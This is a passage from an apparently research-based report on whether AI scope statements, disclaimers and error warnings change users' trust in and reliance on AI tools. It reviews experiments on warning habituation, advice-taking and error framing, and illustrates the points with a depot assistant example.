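An alert about an emerging problem is close to a forecast. CAISO could count how often the problem then occurs, and how often problems occur without an alert. Khuhro recounts that someone at an industry conference asked how to test for such misses. The panel advised comparing the AI's output with established methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people in the loop. This is sensible, but Khuhro gives figures for speed but not for missed events, so a reader can't tell how far to rely on the absence of an alert.

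CAISO is also exploring models that would forecast capacity margins (roughly, how much spare generating capacity each area has) and is first checking them against conventional methods. Khuhro doesn't say that the forecasts will become part of Genie, but Genie's dashboard already shows capacity margins, so it would be an obvious place for them. If they were added, "not really doing predictions" would be false in a planner's sense of "prediction" too.

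In July 2025, Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power* relayed a report that Genie could eventually trigger real-time decisions to reroute power. Khuhro's account doesn't mention this, but if Genie did gain that autonomy, a scope statement from the testing stage would not have prepared staff for it.

### Why a scope statement needs a date and an owner

Some limits last much longer than others. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, designed a different control-room assistant and left the final decision to a person because the software is not legally accountable and can't carry out its own suggestions. A software update won't make it legally accountable, but its inability to act lasts only until somebody connects it to the controls.

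The manager's statement that the depot's assistant is "not a predictive tool" could become outdated within months. Suppose that in March the assistant only answers questions about past work orders. In June, the supplier adds a "week ahead" paragraph to the daily summary, so the statement now appears right under something that looks like a prediction. In September, the depot's IT staff connect the assistant to the planning system, and it starts quoting the real workload forecast. Operators who take the statement seriously will now disregard a tested forecast. An outdated scope statement can therefore cause underreliance as well as overreliance.

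Claims about AI in general go out of date even if the tool stays the same. A manager who wrote "AI can't match professional forecasters" in mid-2025 could have cited Metaculus's 20-point gap. By the following spring, the gap was 1.25 points and no longer statistically significant.

A date helps the operator notice that the statement may be out of date. If the line under the chat box ends with "last checked March 2026" and it is now December, an operator who sees a new "week ahead" paragraph has good reason to ask whether the line still applies. The date should be when someone last compared the statement with the product, which is much more useful than when someone first wrote it.

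The owner is the person who makes that comparison. The supplier would have known nothing about the September change, which the depot made itself, so a better choice is someone at the depot who receives the supplier's release notes, hears about new data connections and can edit the text. Naming the job is safer than naming the person, since people leave. A yearly review would be too slow for this timeline, so the owner should check the statement whenever the tool gets a new function, data source or model, much as the Cabinet Office did with its record for Assist. Checking a five-sentence statement should take a few minutes.

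### Rewriting the sentence

The depot manager could replace "This assistant is not a predictive tool" with this:

> This assistant answers questions about past work orders and summarizes the shift log. It does not forecast workload, deliveries or staffing, and nobody has tested it for that. If an answer includes a remark about what may happen, the reasons given are worth checking, but the remark alone is not enough to plan from. The Forecast tab in the planning system covers next week's workload. The depot systems lead last checked this statement on December 1, 2026.

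"Forecast" is a better verb than "predict" because a language model does predict words. Naming the three things the tool does not forecast also matters, since an operator wondering about Friday's backlog can see that "workload" covers it.

The manager needs the sentence about remarks because the assistant will keep making them. Asking it to avoid them might reduce their number, but some would probably still get through, and a summary of a shift log that never mentioned the next shift would be less useful. Telling operators to ignore all the remarks would waste the useful ones. For example, if the assistant mentions that two mechanics are back on Thursday, the operator should check the rota.

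The pointer to the Forecast tab gives the operator somewhere to look for a prediction. Control rooms already work this way to some extent. Choi and colleagues note that load and weather forecasts reach the control room as separate planning data. Many depots have no such forecast, in which case the manager should write, "The depot has no workload forecast. Ask the shift planner." The planner's estimate may not have a measured error either, but the planner can explain it and will hear about it if it was wrong.

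The new text has two drawbacks. It is about 70 words long, too long for the space under a chat box. The manager could put "Covers past work orders. For next week, use the Forecast tab" there and link to the rest. Listing what the tool doesn't do can also make everything else look safe. An operator may conclude that a count of yesterday's orders needs no checking because it isn't a forecast, so the depot still needs a warning about errors in ordinary answers.

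Nobody has tested this wording. The case for it is inferred from studies of error warnings, which mostly examine whether people accept wrong answers rather than whether they mistake a passing remark for a forecast. Some of the research is encouraging, because the new text names a type of content to doubt, which is one of the two reasons for doubt that Blanchard and colleagues describe. But the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested was also specific, and it didn't change people's conclusions. If the depot's operators respond the same way, the pointer will help more than the exclusion, because it gives them a better number to use.

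The manager could run a small test by showing half the operators the old line and half the new text for two months. The planning system would record how many in each group opened the Forecast tab before booking weekend staff. With 20 operators, only a large difference could be told apart from chance. But if hardly anyone in either group opened the tab, the manager would know that the wording wasn't the main problem, and could try putting the forecast itself in the morning summary.

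## Do disclaimers lower trust in the tool?

A short disclaimer lowers trust slightly, if at all. Longer warnings lower it more clearly, but there is little sign that they help people decide better what to believe. Most of the evidence comes from paid online participants who saw a warning once and whose jobs didn't depend on the answer. A professional who has used the same tool for a year may respond differently.

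### Seven words or three hundred

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. In the first experiment, most of the 603 US adults read an article that ChatGPT had written in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. One group saw the disclaimer after the article. Another group read a 174-word warning before the article, which said that AI can repeat human biases and produce false claims.

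Participants then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information in general. They also rated their agreement with statements the article supported, such as that lower taxes for high earners would benefit all of society. These agreement ratings measured how much the article had influenced them.

A second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. The warning was longer, at 301 words, and described this kind of fabrication. After the article, some participants also read a 77-word correction saying that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. The table compares each group with people who read the same article, labeled as ChatGPT's work, without any warning.

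| What people read | Trust in AI-generated information | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer (7 words) | No significant change | No significant change |
| General warning (174 words) | Lower | No significant change |
| Warning about fake experts and statistics (301 words) | Lower | No significant change |
| Correction (77 words) | No significant change | Lower |
| 301-word warning and correction | Lower | Lower, with no clear influence left |

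The evidence that the disclaimer didn't affect trust is weak. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations fit the data, favored "no effect" over "some effect" by only 1.57 to 1. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust by at most 0.18 standard deviations. The disclaimer study had about 100 people in each group, so an effect that small would reach statistical significance about a quarter of the time at best. The evidence that the disclaimer didn't weaken the article's influence is stronger, at 5.78 to 1.

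The 301-word warning may also have had a larger effect than it appears to in the table. It reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, which narrowly missed statistical significance, while the correction reduced it by 0.36. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

Even so, people in both experiments came to trust AI less in general but still largely accepted the claims in this particular article. Spearing and colleagues suspect that participants, who had only the article to go on, knew too little economics to see what was wrong with it. An operator who distrusts the assistant but doesn't know how many orders the team closed yesterday is in a similar position, except that the operator can check the work order list.

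### Less trust, but no more confidence

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested much fuller risk information with 500 US adults. It concerned health, where the stakes are higher than in most office work, but it is useful here because it separates trust in a tool from confidence in knowing when to use it.

A baseline group of 116 people saw only the words "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, someone writes that they and their partner want to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

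The cards came in four versions. They described either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without extra cards on the causes, such as that a model generates text from probabilities. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and then rate its importance, so the cards probably got far more attention than a footer disclaimer does.

Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and answered questions about their attitudes. Trust averaged 3.13 on a five-point scale in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had seen cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. At that difference, a random person from the baseline group would be more trusting than a random person who had seen cards about 62% of the time. People who had seen cards were also less willing to act on a chatbot's advice or share personal information with it.

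Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did, even though the example conversations in every version were about health. Explaining the causes may have lowered trust by another 0.21 standard deviations, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071).

The study shows that a set of cards lowers trust more than a disclaimer does. It doesn't compare a disclaimer with no disclaimer, because the baseline group saw one too. The baseline figure of 3.13 might have been the same without it.

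People's confidence in deciding when to use a language model did not differ significantly with the cards (3.85 on average) and without them (3.97). Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to increase it. Participants' comments may explain this, since many wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few mentioned what they would verify or how. One felt that the tool's unreliability made it useless unless people had "a structured way of using it".

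Results differed greatly by AI literacy, which the researchers measured with two quiz questions, one on how a language model produces text and one on how to treat the information it provides. In the baseline group, people who knew the least trusted the tools most and were the most confident about when to use them. Read as points on the five-point scales, the estimates imply that cards lowered trust by about 0.7 among people who got both questions wrong and by only 0.1 among people who got both right. Confidence about when to use the tools fell by about 0.6 in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in the second.

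These estimates are rough. The researchers ran at least ten such comparisons, so chance alone could have produced a significant result. The result for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for this, but the result for trust (p = 0.033) would not.

If the pattern is real, losing confidence may have been good for some participants. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works but is sure they know when to rely on it has reason to be less sure. But Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes, with a single question on confidence, so the study can't show whether anyone's decisions would have improved. Trials that count how many wrong answers people accept are a better test of that.

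### What a warning can add for people who already expect errors

General disclaimers have little effect, perhaps partly because readers already agree with them, as 70% of respondents did in the survey by Kelley and colleagues. Users and non-users of generative AI gave similar answers, so this belief doesn't seem to depend on having seen the disclaimers.

Respondents disliked general warnings, but such warnings can still be useful. They particularly disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results, yet an operator needs to know that results can vary before running the same report twice.

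Someone who already expects errors can still learn where the errors are. In an invented example, an operator asks a warehouse assistant 120 questions a week and correctly expects about 6 wrong answers. The disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" adds nothing to that belief, and it would be equally true if 1 answer were wrong or 60. The manager then adds a note that counts limited to a single day are often wrong. Each week, 4 of the operator's 20 questions of that kind get wrong answers, compared with 2 of the other 100.

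By checking those 20 answers carefully, the operator will find 4 of the 6 errors, compared with an average of 1 if they checked 20 at random. They still believe that 6 answers in 120 are wrong, so their overall trust in the assistant hasn't changed. A study that measured only trust would therefore show no effect, even though the note was useful. One survey respondent asked for this kind of information: "What categories are more reliable? What % of errors are found?"

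A warning can also change what people expect an error to look like. One of Zhou's participants already knew that chatbots weren't fully accurate, but "did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another had thought some of the example replies were fine until the cards pointed out the faults. Such a warning is useful to an operator who assumes a wrong answer will look wrong. In the survey, 11% of the people who described their checking habits said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. That habit won't catch a wrong but plausible figure such as "47".

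However, examples have their own risks. One participant concluded from a card about privacy that a chatbot could retrieve a real person's medical records. Others dismissed the examples because the replies were worse than any they had seen, and one attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. Examples from the tool people use themselves would be harder to dismiss.

A warning can also remind people of something they know but aren't thinking about. An operator with a report due in five minutes may not be thinking about error rates. Some people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had checked AI results at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. These users seem to need a reminder most, though they have also seen the disclaimer more often than anyone else.

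### Do users stop seeing repeated warnings?

People respond less to something they have seen many times. This effect, called habituation, is a popular explanation for why disclaimers fail, but the best evidence for it comes from security warnings on computers and phones.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) first reports an experiment in which fifteen people looked at images of security warnings on five consecutive days while a scanner recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes. Each warning appeared four times a day. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell with each repetition. People's eyes also rested on fewer points per image, from an average of about nine on the first day to about seven on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

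A scanner can't show whether people act on a warning, so the researchers then ran a three-week experiment with 102 students using their own Android phones. Every weekday, the students chose three apps to download and review from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data.

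At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%. Students whose warnings kept changing in color, symbols and animation still rejected 76%.

The students remembered the rules and still cared about them. They had passed a quiz on the forbidden permissions before starting, and afterwards they rated how concerned they were about those permissions at 6 out of 7. So people can keep believing a warning while acting on it less. In the same way, an operator could agree that AI makes mistakes and still report the "47".

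Part of the decline may have been reasonable learning. The researchers had checked the apps for safety, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and might have concluded that the warnings didn't matter. But both groups had that experience, so learning from it can't explain why the rate stayed 21 points higher with the changing design.

The students saw about 70 warnings each over the three weeks. An operator who asks 20 questions a day would see that many footers within four days. The students' behavior may not predict how soon the operator stops noticing the footer, because the two warnings differ. A permission warning blocks the screen until the user makes a choice, and its list of permissions varies from app to app, whereas a footer requires no response and always has the same wording. Attention to the footer may well fade faster, but a user who skips the hundredth copy misses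 a reminder rather than new information.

The greater danger is that users may not notice when the disclaimer changes. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which people clicked through a rapid series of dialog boxes, and only 14% immediately noticed when the message changed. If the depot manager updates the line under the chat box to cover a new function, the operators who use the assistant most may be the last to notice, so the manager should also announce the change elsewhere.

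Habits that people formed with other messages can make even a new warning less effective. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. In half the groups, people clicked away a routine message about their score after each of the first 14 pictures, then saw a new security warning. The other groups saw the warning after their first picture, with no routine messages beforehand.

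People who had clicked away the routine messages paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to heed it, especially if it looked like those messages. The researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning to check whether fatigue explained the result, and concluded that it didn't. If a workplace assistant puts its tips, legal notices and warnings in the same small grey type, users may learn to ignore all three.

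Habituation also depends on what people stand to lose by ignoring a warning. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, ran an online experiment with 1,236 people in which each correct click on a routine pop-up earned a small bonus. Occasionally a pop-up contained a different instruction, and anyone who clicked through it lost the whole bonus. (The researchers paid everyone in full afterwards.) Significantly fewer people ignored the instruction when they stood to lose money. A first loss also made people slightly more careful, at least for a short time.

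An operator who has had to correct a wrong figure in front of a manager will probably check more carefully for a while too. But in the experiment, the person who clicked bore the loss immediately. At work, an error may surface weeks later in another department, or it may never surface, in which case it won't make anyone more careful.

### Can a disclaimer raise trust by looking honest?

Another popular claim is that a disclaimer can backfire by making the tool seem honest, which may lead people to trust it more. This is plausible, since we often trust a salesperson more after they mention a drawback.

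In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar claims that a disclaimer can increase trust in AI, and calls this the "transparency paradox". In the study, 52 participants rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. The evidence for the paradox comes from remarks that participants wrote at the end. One, for example, wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. Such remarks show that some people react this way, but not how common the reaction is or whether it outweighs the caution that a disclaimer causes in others.

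Todkar's ratings show little about whether disclaimers lower trust, because they are reported only by subject and by whether the text used persuasive phrases, with no comparison of AI texts with and without a disclaimer. Trust in the AI texts averaged 3.84 out of 5, about the same as for finance and lower than for medicine. This is fairly high, but it could have been just as high, or higher, without disclaimers.

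Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly). The average was 3.23 for small type at the end of the text, 3.40 for bold type at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top, and placement had no significant effect. But people who saw no disclaimer, and should have answered 1, gave an average rating of 3.12. Most of the score must therefore reflect something other than the disclaimer, perhaps a habit of choosing the middle of the scale.

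The same problem undermines Todkar's suggestion that users have become blind to banners. The suggestion rests on a 0.01-point difference between the AI banner and no disclaimer, and the study didn't test repeated exposure.

Better experiments give the honesty claim little support. Spearing and colleagues compared ChatGPT's disclaimer with no disclaimer and found no significant change in trust, though a small rise or fall could have gone undetected. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered trust slightly.

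The cards in the study by Zhou and colleagues lowered a set of ratings of the tools that included honesty. But the cards came from researchers and described faults in other people's conversations, so people had no reason to credit the chatbot with candor. They might give a supplier that credit for its own disclaimer. The same researchers mention an experiment in which certifications raised people's trust in an AI system before they had used it and made them less vigilant. However, a certificate is a recommendation, so this doesn't show that admitting faults has the same effect.

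To test the claim properly, researchers would need to show people the same answers with and without the supplier's disclaimer, and ask them separately how honest and how accurate they think the tool is. A disclaimer could make the tool look more honest but less accurate, so a single trust score might not change.

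## Do warnings stop people from following wrong answers?

Warnings sometimes stop people from following wrong answers, but not reliably. In the experiments below, a general warning reduced the share of wrong answers people accepted on some tasks and made no clear difference on others. None took place in a real workplace. Two had a medical theme, but only one of those required medical knowledge. The experiments are useful because they recorded how people treated particular answers, not just what they thought of AI in general.

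### Students who rarely took the advice

The most familiar warning had no detectable effect on medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued that the other was correct. One group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." All the students could then change their diagnosis.

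Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if the odds of switching were the same in both groups, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Given the 15.3% rate without the warning, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with it. The word "fail" in the title is too strong, because the warning could have halved or doubled the switching rate and the trial might not have detected the change.

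Few students in either group took the advice. Kıyak and colleagues also measured the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own answer toward the adviser's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). It averaged 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already so low that a warning couldn't reduce it much further. That may be part of the explanation, but a rate of 15% could still have fallen.

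A bigger limitation is that the trial couldn't show whether anyone followed a wrong answer. The researchers deliberately wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Even a large drop in switching would have shown only that the warning made students less willing to change their diagnosis.

One result weakly suggests that the warning made students think. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who weren't warned. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

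### A disclaimer that worked on one task out of two

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 online participants two kinds of question: difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question alone, read advice generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for correct answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was good or bad.

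One group saw the advice unchanged. A second group saw it with a disclaimer at the end that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third group saw red or pink highlights on the words for which the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group got advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the answer themselves.

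The first two rows of the table show how often people followed advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The last two rows, calculated from those rates, show how many times people would correctly follow or reject the advice per 100 such disagreements, depending on how often the advice is right.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
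| Right advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Correct decisions if half the advice is right | 55 | 64 | 57 | 61 |
| Correct decisions if 90% of the advice is right | 64 | 70 | 53 | 59 |

Bo and colleagues calculated an "appropriate reliance ratio" by dividing how often people followed right advice by how often they followed wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they followed both equally often. With plain advice, the ratio was 1.17, so people were only slightly more likely to follow the advice when it was right. The disclaimer raised the ratio to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Neither of the other methods raised it significantly.

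Highlighting and unstated answers reduced overreliance more than the disclaimer did, but people who saw them also followed less of the right advice. Those drops could be due to chance. If they are real, whether the methods help depends on how often the tool is right. Both look useful in the experiment, where half the advice was wrong, but they would do more harm than good with a tool that is right nine times out of ten. An experiment with a lot of wrong advice therefore favors anything that makes people more cautious.

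The disclaimer would help in both cases, if its effect is real. But each group received only about 100 pieces of wrong advice on the logic questions, so a difference of 12 percentage points is about a dozen answers. The researchers also compared three methods with plain advice, and correcting for this would raise the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.12.

The disclaimer also didn't significantly improve people's final answers. Across all groups, people answered 36% of the logic questions correctly before seeing advice and 46% after. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62%. A better ratio doesn't necessarily mean better answers, partly because someone who rejects wrong advice and keeps their own wrong answer still counts as relying appropriately.

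The results for the jars were less encouraging. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved from their first guess toward the advice. Someone who first guessed 500, was told 700 and settled on 600 scored 0.5. If following the advice means moving more than halfway, the rate of following bad advice fell from 61% to 53% with the disclaimer, and the rate for good advice fell from 80% to 74%. Neither change was statistically significant. If it means adopting the advice almost completely, the rate for bad advice fell significantly, from 32% to 21%, while the rate for good advice fell from 47% to 39%, which could be due to chance.

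People who saw the disclaimer held back from adopting the advice in full, but there is no good evidence that they became better at telling good estimates from bad ones. None of the three methods improved the appropriate reliance ratio for the jars under any definition the researchers used.

The results probably differed between the tasks partly because a careful reader can find a flaw in a logical argument but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. Bo and colleagues also note that the advice about the jars was longer and more detailed, which may have led some people to accept it without much thought and others to ignore it.

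The disclaimer may also have affected confidence. On the logic questions, people generally gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they made the right choice. Among people who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. This could matter at work, because someone who is unsure of a figure is more likely to say so when passing it on.

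However, participants couldn't follow the disclaimer's instruction to verify the information, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The experiment therefore tested whether a reminder to verify makes people think harder, not whether it makes them check the answer. An operator who can open the work order list might benefit more from the same disclaimer, but might also benefit less, because Bo's participants had already worked on the question themselves, which tends to make people more critical of advice.

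### An error that anyone could see

Checking was much easier in three experiments by Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants labeled images of invented tissue samples positive or negative according to whether dark or light cells were more common. The task required no medical knowledge.

A simulated AI suggested a label for each of the first 60 samples. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same mix of colors, such as 40% dark and 60% light. The researchers then had participants label another 25 samples without the AI to see whether they had picked up its mistake. The table shows how often people mislabeled samples with the mix that the AI got wrong.

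| Experiment | What people read first | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | Nothing about errors | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second (198 people) | Nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Third (243 people) | Nothing about errors | 35% | 24% |
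| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the general warning was a short statement, shown on its own screen, that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. People who read it made significantly fewer errors, even though they saw it only once, before the task. This is the best result for a general warning in any of these studies.

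Vicente and Matute then repeated the experiment with new participants and added a group that never had the AI's help. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. They argue that it still protected people once the AI was off, because the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than the group without AI, while the warned group no longer did. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups' error rates, 15% and 24%, was not statistically significant, so the evidence for protection is suggestive at best.

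The second and third experiments conflict less than they seem to. The third had just over 80 people in each AI group, and their scores varied so much that it can't rule out a benefit as large as the one in the second. When the AI was on, the combined error rate across the two experiments was roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it. The most reasonable reading is that the warning has a modest benefit.

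Even with a warning, people who used the AI in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on the affected samples as people who worked alone. This comparison overstates the AI's harm, because the AI also helped people with samples that had the opposite mix of colors. Across all 60 samples, the error rate was about 6% with the AI, whether or not people had read the warning, and about 3% without the AI.

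Vicente and Matute acknowledge that nobody needs AI for a task this easy, but argue that organizations also introduce AI to save time or staff, sometimes where people would do the job better alone. The more useful lesson for an operator is that a person can follow a wrong suggestion even when the evidence against it is on the same screen.

People followed the AI's wrong suggestions even when they knew it made mistakes. In the second experiment, 82% of people who had read no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its recommendations, compared with 93% of those who had read one. In the first experiment, people who had been told nothing about errors estimated the AI's error rate at 22% on average. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true figure of 17%, yet they followed the AI's wrong suggestions most often.

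The warnings did not noticeably increase underreliance. In the first experiment, people who read about the error rate did about as well as the others on samples the AI labeled correctly. But they could see that those labels were right. An operator who can't tell by looking whether a count is right might reject some correct counts after reading the same warning.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"?

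A supplier that knows its tool's error rate can state it as the share of answers that are wrong or the share that are right. Psychologists have long known that such wording can affect judgment. In one classic experiment that Vicente and Matute cite, people rated a medical treatment as more effective when it had a "50% success rate" than when it had a "50% failure rate".

Vicente and Matute's first experiment doesn't show that the wording "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", although they conclude that emphasizing errors works better. The error rate was 13% for people who read "20% wrong" and 20% for people who read "80% correct", but the difference was far from significant. The "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than people who read nothing about errors, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The "80% correct" group didn't differ significantly from the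 people who read nothing about errors.

The participants' estimates don't fit the usual explanation either. People who read "80% correct" afterwards guessed an error rate of 35%, compared with 27% in the "20% wrong" group. If "80% correct" had made the AI seem more reliable, the people who read it should have guessed the lower rate.

Earlier research is divided on whether the wording matters. According to Vicente and Matute, Kim and Song compared the same two figures with no information. Both wordings lowered trust and made people less likely to accept the AI's suggestions, with no difference between the two. An older experiment by Lacson and colleagues found that the wording did affect how people used an automated aid.

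Suppliers therefore have a stronger reason to publish a figure than to prefer either wording. "Wrong in 1 answer out of 5" is still a sensible choice, since it takes no extra effort and draws attention to the errors users have to look for. But an overall rate can leave out the most useful fact. Here, neither group knew that all the AI's errors concerned one kind of sample.

### Better at spotting errors, but just as likely to share them

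Warnings can also help people tell true statements from false ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 US adults to judge 18 answers each. Six were genuine, six contained a subtle invention and six an obvious one. In one example, the subtle version changed "white" to a "pale violet hue", while the obvious one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies were guarding the secret. About half the participants saw every answer tagged with a warning that responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

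People who saw the tag rated 32% of the subtle inventions as inaccurate, while people who didn't see it rated 25% of them as inaccurate. For obvious inventions, the figures were 57% and 48%. Ratings of genuine answers hardly changed, from 3.98 to 4.00 on a five-point accuracy scale. The tag didn't make people more suspicious of everything, which is the main worry about general warnings.

The improvement was small, though. Even with the tag, people missed two in three subtle inventions. Choosing points on the five-point scale at random would have caught more of them, because two of the points counted as "inaccurate".

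Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. The tag led people to dislike more of the invented answers, but it had no significant effect on how many they liked or shared. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people share things for reasons other than accuracy. An operator in an office might likewise doubt a summary but forward it anyway because the manager is waiting.

The test was also easier than real work in some respects. Participants rated the accuracy of every answer, so even those who saw no tag were thinking about accuracy, and two-thirds of the answers were false. The researchers had prompted GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, to invent the errors. An operator using a current assistant may see dozens of correct answers before an error, and that error is unlikely to be as obvious as some of those in the test.

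### Why the results differ

Warnings seem to work better when users can see the error. The largest reductions came in two of Vicente and Matute's experiments, where participants only had to look at the image to see the error. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the tag helped slightly more with obvious inventions than with subtle ones. Bo's disclaimer improved the ratio for arguments people could examine but not for beans they couldn't count, and Kıyak's students had no error to find.

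But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because Vicente and Matute's third experiment used the same easy task as the second and found that the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. A warning can work when the error is visible, but people still have to look for it. The warehouse assistant's "47" is more like the jar of beans, where the error is hard to see, so a warning can help only if it leads the operator to check another source.

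The studies also differ in how much people relied on the AI to begin with. A warning can't prevent much overreliance if people already reject most of the advice. Without a warning, Kıyak's students switched to ChatGPT's diagnosis 15% of the time, while Bo's participants followed wrong advice on the logic questions 56% of the time. Both groups had already committed to their own answers, unlike an operator who asks for a count. A warning could reduce overreliance more for the operator, who may accept nearly everything, but the operator also has less to check the answer against.

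Heavy reliance on a tool without a warning doesn't guarantee that adding one will help, either. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, the unwarned group followed wrong suggestions more than the unwarned groups in the other experiments did, yet the warning helped least.

These studies don't show whether a warning works better before the task or on the screen throughout, because none of them compared the same text in both positions. Vicente and Matute's participants read a warning once, while participants in the other studies saw one with the advice, and both approaches had mixed results. The banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested stayed above the chat for the whole conversation and didn't reliably change people's conclusions, so keeping a warning in view is not enough by itself.

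An early warning may work by stopping reliance from growing. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who had read nothing about errors followed more of the wrong suggestions as the AI-assisted phase went on, while those who had read an error or accuracy rate stayed about as cautious as at the start. In the third experiment, however, errors rose in both AI groups. Most sessions in these studies lasted ten to sixteen minutes, so they can't show what happens when someone sees the same warning every day for a year.

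Whether a warning appears to work also depends on what the study measures. In Nahar and colleagues' study, the warning appeared to work when judged by accuracy ratings but not when judged by sharing. Kıyak and colleagues measured switching, which can't show whether people became better at judging the advice. Of the four studies, only Bo's reports a single measure that covers both following right advice and following wrong advice.

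A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a warning does nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest that would matter. They ran four tests of whether a banner about flattery changed people's judgments or intentions, and could rule out a benefit of that size in only one. The banners may therefore have had a small effect that the study couldn't confirm.

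### Are general warnings the weakest option?

Blanchard and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed. That conclusion rests on little evidence, because only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning (Kıyak, Bo and Spearing, each with colleagues). Spearing's study was about whether people believed an article, and Kıyak's couldn't distinguish good advice from bad.

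The review also understates the disclaimer's effect in the third study, Bo's. The disclaimer was the only method that significantly improved appropriate reliance, though only on the logic questions, and it didn't significantly lower participants' ratings of how accurate the advice seemed. Yet Blanchard and colleagues describe the study as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. Bo's was also the only one of the three studies to compare a general warning with highlighting and unstated answers on the same task, and the warning performed no worse.

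The review does not include Vicente and Matute's experiments, which appeared at the end of April. Their results support the word "mixed", since the same warning cut errors by about two-fifths, from 30% to 17%, in one experiment and by less than a tenth in the next. They don't support "weakest", because the first reduction is large for a few words that people read once, and the experiments didn't compare the warning with source links or highlighting. The review also leaves out a study by Nahar and colleagues, which found another modest success for warnings.

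Blanchard and colleagues' practical conclusion, that warnings alone are unlikely to produce appropriate reliance, is better supported. Vicente and Matute gave people an easy task in which the error was plainly visible, and warned them minutes beforehand. In the third experiment, those people still got nearly a third of the affected samples wrong.

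## Do professionals use AI output differently once they have been warned?

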